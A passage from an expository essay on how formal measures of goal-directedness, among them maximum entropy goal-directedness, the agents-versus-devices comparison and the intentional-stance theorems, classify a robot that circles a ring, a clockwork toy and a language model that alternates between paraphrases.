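Flint prefers to require that the system be robust to disturbance, as in his original definition. This is a better requirement, but with orderings it needs two safeguards. We have to choose the function in advance, as with activities, and it should score what happens in the world, not the system's commands. Suppose someone swaps two wires in the robot, so that the command to move clockwise sends it anticlockwise. A robot that monitors its position and changes its commands will still go round clockwise. The clockwork toy, with its gears reversed, will run the other way until its spring runs down. Shah's function fits the toy both before and after the reversal only if it rewards turning the gears.

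The function must also rule out most of what could happen. "Obey the laws of motion" is simple and still holds however the system is pushed, but it rules out nothing. Flint saw the need for a measure of how tightly a system constrains its future, one that would give a constant function a score of zero. He had no such measure that also worked for the traveller who wants to go ever faster, because her utility has no peak whose width one could measure.

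*Defining optimization* doesn't regard trivial targets as a serious problem, though it says that a good definition has to deal with them. For cycles, requiring the function to be chosen in advance, simple, demanding and robust largely deals with them. These requirements exclude the planet and the stone, because neither goes back to its old path or place after a push. They admit the robot that goes round despite the swapped wires, but they also admit the dripping tap.

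## What do formal measures of goal-directedness in AI agents say about a system that loops?

Every behaviour fits some utility function, but assuming a goal may still help us predict some systems much more than others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that this predictive value is what justifies talk of goals. We take what he called the *intentional stance* when we predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. We take the *physical stance* when we predict its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics. Most people find the physical stance more useful for a planet and the intentional stance more useful for a dog.

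AI researchers have turned Dennett's idea into several formal measures. A robot that circles forever can get the lowest or highest possible score, depending on what its supposed goal is allowed to refer to.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. One first chooses which variables count as the system's decisions, and a utility function that it might be maximizing. For each average utility that a system could achieve, one then finds the most random way of behaving that achieves it. This gives a family of forecasts, from hopeless to expert, that assume nothing about the system beyond the goal and how well it does. The score compares the best of these forecasts with guessing at random:

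MEG = max over p of E[ Σ (log p(d | s) − log(1/n)) ]

Here p is a forecast from the family, d is a decision, s is the situation in which the system makes it, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For a single decision, each forecast gives an option a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility. At β = 0, all options are equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1.

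In the paper's main example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right and goes toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best forecast has β = log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

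With n options, the score per decision lies between 0 and log n. It reaches log n when the system's behaviour is either the single best or the single worst for that utility function. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore also scores 0.69, because always avoiding it by accident is as unlikely as always reaching it by accident.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. Measured against the environment's own reward, agents that moved randomly 10%, 50% and 90% of the time scored 2.4, 0.20 and less than 0.01 nats. When the researchers instead used a neural network to find the best-fitting utility function over squares, the same agents scored 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09 nats.

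They also widened the goal from one square to four. An optimal agent's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 (16.8 with three squares), because a wider goal is easier to reach by accident. The score for the best-fitting utility stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent still headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described this well.

### The robot on the ring

The robot always moves clockwise round A, B and C, although it could stay put or move anticlockwise. Suppose first that its utility depends only on where it is. It can reach any of the three places in one step, counting "stay" as a step, so the forecast for its next place is the same wherever it is now. A forecast that favours A is right a third of the time, and loses more on the other moves than it gains. Over complete laps, the best forecast gives each place a probability of one third, which is the same as guessing at random,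 so the score is 0.

This follows from the paper's mathematics. As β changes, the accuracy of the forecast changes at a rate equal to the robot's utility minus the utility that the forecast predicts. At β = 0 the forecast is that the robot moves at random, and a random walker's average utility equals the robot's over complete laps. The rate is therefore zero, and because accuracy is a concave function of β, accuracy peaks at β = 0. An unfinished lap makes almost no difference. After 100 moves from A, the robot has arrived at B 34 times and at A and C 33 times each, and its total score is only 0.01 even with the best-fitting utility.

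If each clockwise move is worth 1 and other moves are worth nothing, going clockwise is the only optimal behaviour. The robot therefore gets the maximum score of log 3, or about 1.10 nats per decision.

The same method gives long-run scores per decision for other behaviours, using the best-fitting utility of each kind:

| Behaviour | Utility on places | Utility on directions | Utility on places and directions together |
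|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Go round clockwise | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Shuttle between A and B | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Choose at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, a robot that has settled down scores as highly goal-directed, while one that circles scores no better than random. In the last column, anything predictable gets the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic system has the highest possible score with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. They recommend choosing variables that exclude the actions, such as states.

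On the ring that precaution isn't enough. Anyone who knows the sequence of places can work out the moves, so if the utility can score the whole sequence, every predictable robot again gets the maximum score. This happens in one version of MEG, which allows any utility over a chosen set of variables, if the set contains the robot's place at every step. Avoiding it requires limiting how the utility combines the places as well as which variables it uses.

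### Adding a disturbance

A clockwork toy that circles the ring also scores 1.10 on MEG, the same as the robot, as long as we list stopping and reversing among the toy's options. The mouse example was a harder test because the cheese could be on either side, so only a mouse that responded to the cheese's position would reliably get it.

Swapping the wires and reversing the gears can provide a similar test on the ring. Suppose someone makes these changes on half of all days. The robot corrects its commands and still scores 1.10 for clockwise travel, but the toy goes clockwise only half the time. The best forecast for the toy gives clockwise a probability of one half and the other two options a quarter each, and the score is 0.06. The toy scores only 0.41 even with the utility over directions that suits it best, which rewards movement either way.

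MEG can distinguish a robot that maintains its cycle from a toy that merely repeats one, but only if the person using it includes a disturbance to the cycle. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures behaviour only in the circumstances the system meets. They suggest extending it to deliberate interventions, and cite an earlier definition by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which says that an agent is a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change.

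MEG is less helpful for telling whether a cycle is an end or a means. Suppose the robot charges a battery by circling, and affects the battery only through its position. A theorem in "Measuring Goal-Directedness" implies that the robot's score for its sequence of positions is at least as high as its score for the battery. We should therefore expect a high score for circling even if the robot's only goal is to charge the battery.

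### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead compares goal-based explanations of a system's behaviour with mechanical ones. It starts with even odds that the system is an "agent", which acts to achieve a goal, or a "device", which just reacts to its inputs. It then calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each description and updates the odds by Bayes' rule.

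The test system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device description, the triangle has a set of habits, each a tendency to act in a certain way given its last move and what is in front of it. In the agent description, the triangle is trying to reach one of the four balloons, perhaps making some mistakes.

In one test, a triangle ran in circles for 25 steps. The penalty for poor prediction (the negative logarithm of the probability) was 18.01 for the device description and 37.48 for the agent description. The odds favoured a device by more than 250 million to one. Orseau and colleagues call circling prototypical device-like behaviour, since simple reactions explain it without any goal. In open space, four reactions are enough, such as "after moving up, move right".

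But none of the four goals involved circling. Guessing each move at random would have given a penalty of 25 × ln 4, or 34.7, so the agent description did worse than random guessing. If we add a fifth goal, "keep going round this loop", and give all five equal weight, the paper's formula reduces the penalty for the agent description to 4.9, and the odds become about 500,000 to one in favour of an agent. The two descriptions would tie if the new goal were one of roughly 2.5 million equally likely goals. The result for circling therefore depends mostly on which goals are included and how probable each is beforehand.

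Orseau and colleagues also describe a more general version, in which shorter descriptions are more probable. This version does classify a clock as a device, but only narrowly. "Advance one minute every minute" is about as short as a description can be, and saying that the clock wants to advance as many minutes as possible is no shorter and predicts nothing more. A thermostat is also borderline, because "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

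The clock's lack of foresight isn't what makes it a device. One of the neural networks in the Go program AlphaGo picks moves by reaction alone, but describing it as wanting to win is far shorter than describing it mechanically, which takes an enormous list of numbers. In one version of their method, Orseau and colleagues also double the penalty for complicated goals, because the length of the agent description otherwise leaves out the planning, and everything may look like an agent. When two descriptions are as close in length as the clock's, an adjustment like this can decide whether the system counts as an agent or a device.

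A patrol may be classified differently. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The device description had a penalty of 64.5, while the agent description had a penalty of 92.1 if it allowed only one goal and 30.3 if it allowed changes of goal. Each change adds to the penalty, by about 6 nats at step 100, which is as much as guessing four or five moves at random. A robot patrolling between two distant rooms in a maze could therefore count as an agent with alternating goals. On a straight corridor it would probably count as a device, because "keep going until you reach a wall, then turn back" describes everything it does.

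### A goal for every clock

A later mathematical result makes it harder to tell agents from devices by their behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask which goals and beliefs one could consistently attribute to a system, given how it would respond to any series of inputs. They represent goals and beliefs together as an imagined environment in which an event called "success" may occur at any step. The system counts as rational if it maximizes the probability that success occurs at least once, even if it cannot tell whether success has occurred.

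Endless circling can be the only best behaviour for a goal that needs to succeed just once. Suppose each clockwise move has a 1% chance of bringing success, and doing anything else rules out success from then on. A robot that believes this, and never learns whether it has succeeded, should go clockwise forever. If doing something else didn't rule out later success, the robot could stop for a week and still be certain to succeed eventually, so circling without a break would not be the only best behaviour.

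The same construction works for any deterministic system, including a clock. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a system is the only best solution for some goal exactly when it is deterministic. A watchman who tosses a coin to choose between two routes is never the only best solution, because always taking one of them would do just as well, so by this criterion his goal is less definite than a clock's.

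The ranking can change if the system has limited abilities. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), which contains the proofs, discusses the "absent-minded driver", who must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off he takes the first, and if he never does he misses both, so his best policy is to decide at random. A robot without memory at the midpoint between two doors has a similar problem. If it has time for two trips and must visit both doors, any fixed rule sends it to the same door twice. Tossing a fair coin for each trip succeeds half the time, and no other rule available to a robot without memory does as well.

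The beliefs we attribute to a system also have to change sensibly over time. McGregor and colleagues show that we can always update them by Bayes' rule if we also assume at each step that success has not yet occurred. On this reading, the clockwise robot begins every lap with the same belief, that success is still to come. They also allow a second reading, on which the robot believes after 100 moves that there is a 63% chance it has already succeeded, but carries on in case it hasn't. The robot's movements fit both readings equally well.

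McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the approach in "Agents and Devices", because behaviour that is optimal for some goal has no special feature to test for. But Orseau and colleagues already accept that every physical system can be described both as an agent and as a device, and ask only which description predicts better for its length. The theorem does show how much this comparison depends on the preference for short descriptions. McGregor and colleagues' framework has no such preference, which they list as a limitation. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real system by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does.

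### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Measures of goal-directedness depend heavily on the choice of variables and goals. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that there is nothing objective to measure. They argue that a score shows only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples to MEG are weak. They say that if the maze has no cheese, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every strategy is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. But when nothing the mouse does affects its utility, the only forecast in the family is a random guess, and MEG gives every mouse a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply, about the missing cheese, that 0 is then also the highest possible score. That is true, but a score of 0 is most naturally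 read as no evidence of the goal, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there is none.

Their objection about detail is stronger. How do we tell whether a mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese right now? The same problem arises with the clockwise robot, which scores 0.41 for the goal of moving in either direction and 1.10 for the goal of moving clockwise. Its owner may have wanted only a robot that never stands still, but a measure based on predictive accuracy will give the narrower goal a higher score.

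They also point out that MEG represents the world as a network of causes without loops, which causes difficulty when two mice each decide in response to the other's decision. A system that cycles over time doesn't cause this problem, because the network contains a separate variable for each moment. If each mouse responds to the other's previous move, their network has no loop either, though calculating what they should do may take far too long.

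Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks and tested whether another program could tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that a network doesn't directly encode its goal. Two artificial sorting tasks are weak evidence for such a general claim, but circling does illustrate their point that very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. To circle, one robot might follow a compass, another a wall, and a third a stored list of moves.

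Tom Everitt, one of MEG's designers, has since worked with other colleagues on a method that separates having a goal from being able to achieve it. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the method first measures what an agent can do, then works out the best it could achieve with those abilities, and checks how fully it uses them. If we told the robot to circle, this could show how fully it was using its abilities to do so, but it wouldn't help with a clock that nobody has given a task.

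Bedau gives three reasons for rejecting a related view, that a system has a goal only if people take a suitable interest in it. The view implies that nothing had a goal before there were people. It also implies that forms of life nobody ever discovers have no goals. Finally, caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

The first two reasons don't count against the formal measures, because each choice of variables has a definite score whether or not anyone has made that choice. The robot's 1.10 for clockwise moves is as objective as a train's speed relative to the platform, and an undiscovered bacterium has scores too. The third reason does count against them, because a clockwork toy gets the highest possible score if we choose clockwise moves as its utility, even though it is only a toy.

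Bedau's own account ties goals to benefit, so goals are independent of observers only if benefit is. He does not rule out that people project value onto nature. If they do, he says, they may project goals onto it as well.

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) equates pursuing a goal with a fall in entropy, which happens when many different starting points lead to a few final states. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so information about the starting point never disappears but moves somewhere the observer isn't looking. After someone knocks a clock's pendulum, it returns to its usual swing, but the warmth of the surrounding air still carries a trace of how hard the knock was. If the observer counts the air as part of the system, the entropy no longer falls, so by this definition the system no longer has a goal.

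Samengo's main example is a gas in a box with two halves, where a demon works a door that lets molecules pass only to the left. Someone who can't see the demon might say that the gas wants to shrink. If the demon stops working at weekends, this description becomes less accurate, and the observer needs a model that distinguishes weekdays from weekends. If the demon also leaves the door open when it stops work on Friday, the gas expands and shrinks once a week. On Samengo's account, the system then has a goal from Monday to Friday if we leave out the demon, and at no time if we include it. But an observer can't attribute a goal to everything that loops. An ideal orbiting planet keeps all the information about where it started, so its entropy does not fall, however often it goes round.

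### A loop of paraphrases

Language models make these choices harder. Suppose a model rewords a sentence, then keeps rewording its own output, and after several rounds alternates between two wordings.

MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful. A model that always picks the most probable next word gets the maximum score whatever it writes. A better target would be something the text affects, such as whether a reader thinks the meaning has stayed the same. But many other wordings would preserve the meaning equally well, so a high score would be evidence that the model has a goal of paraphrasing, not of alternating between two particular wordings. To test for a goal of alternating, one could replace one of the two wordings with a third and see whether the model returned to the original pair.

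One sentence would not be enough to compare the agent and device descriptions, because two habits fully explain the alternation: write the second wording after the first, and the first after the second. Over thousands of sentences, the device description would need a new pair of habits for each one, whereas the goal "keep the meaning and change the words" covers them all. The agent description might then be better overall, but this goal gives the model no reason to return to the first wording when it could write a third, so the loop would still need a mechanical explanation.

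The result of applying McGregor and colleagues' theorem to the model depends on how the model picks its words. If it always picks the most probable word, its alternation is the only best behaviour for some goal, as with a clock. If it picks partly at random, its behaviour is not the only best one for any goal, even if it alternates between the same two wordings nearly every time.
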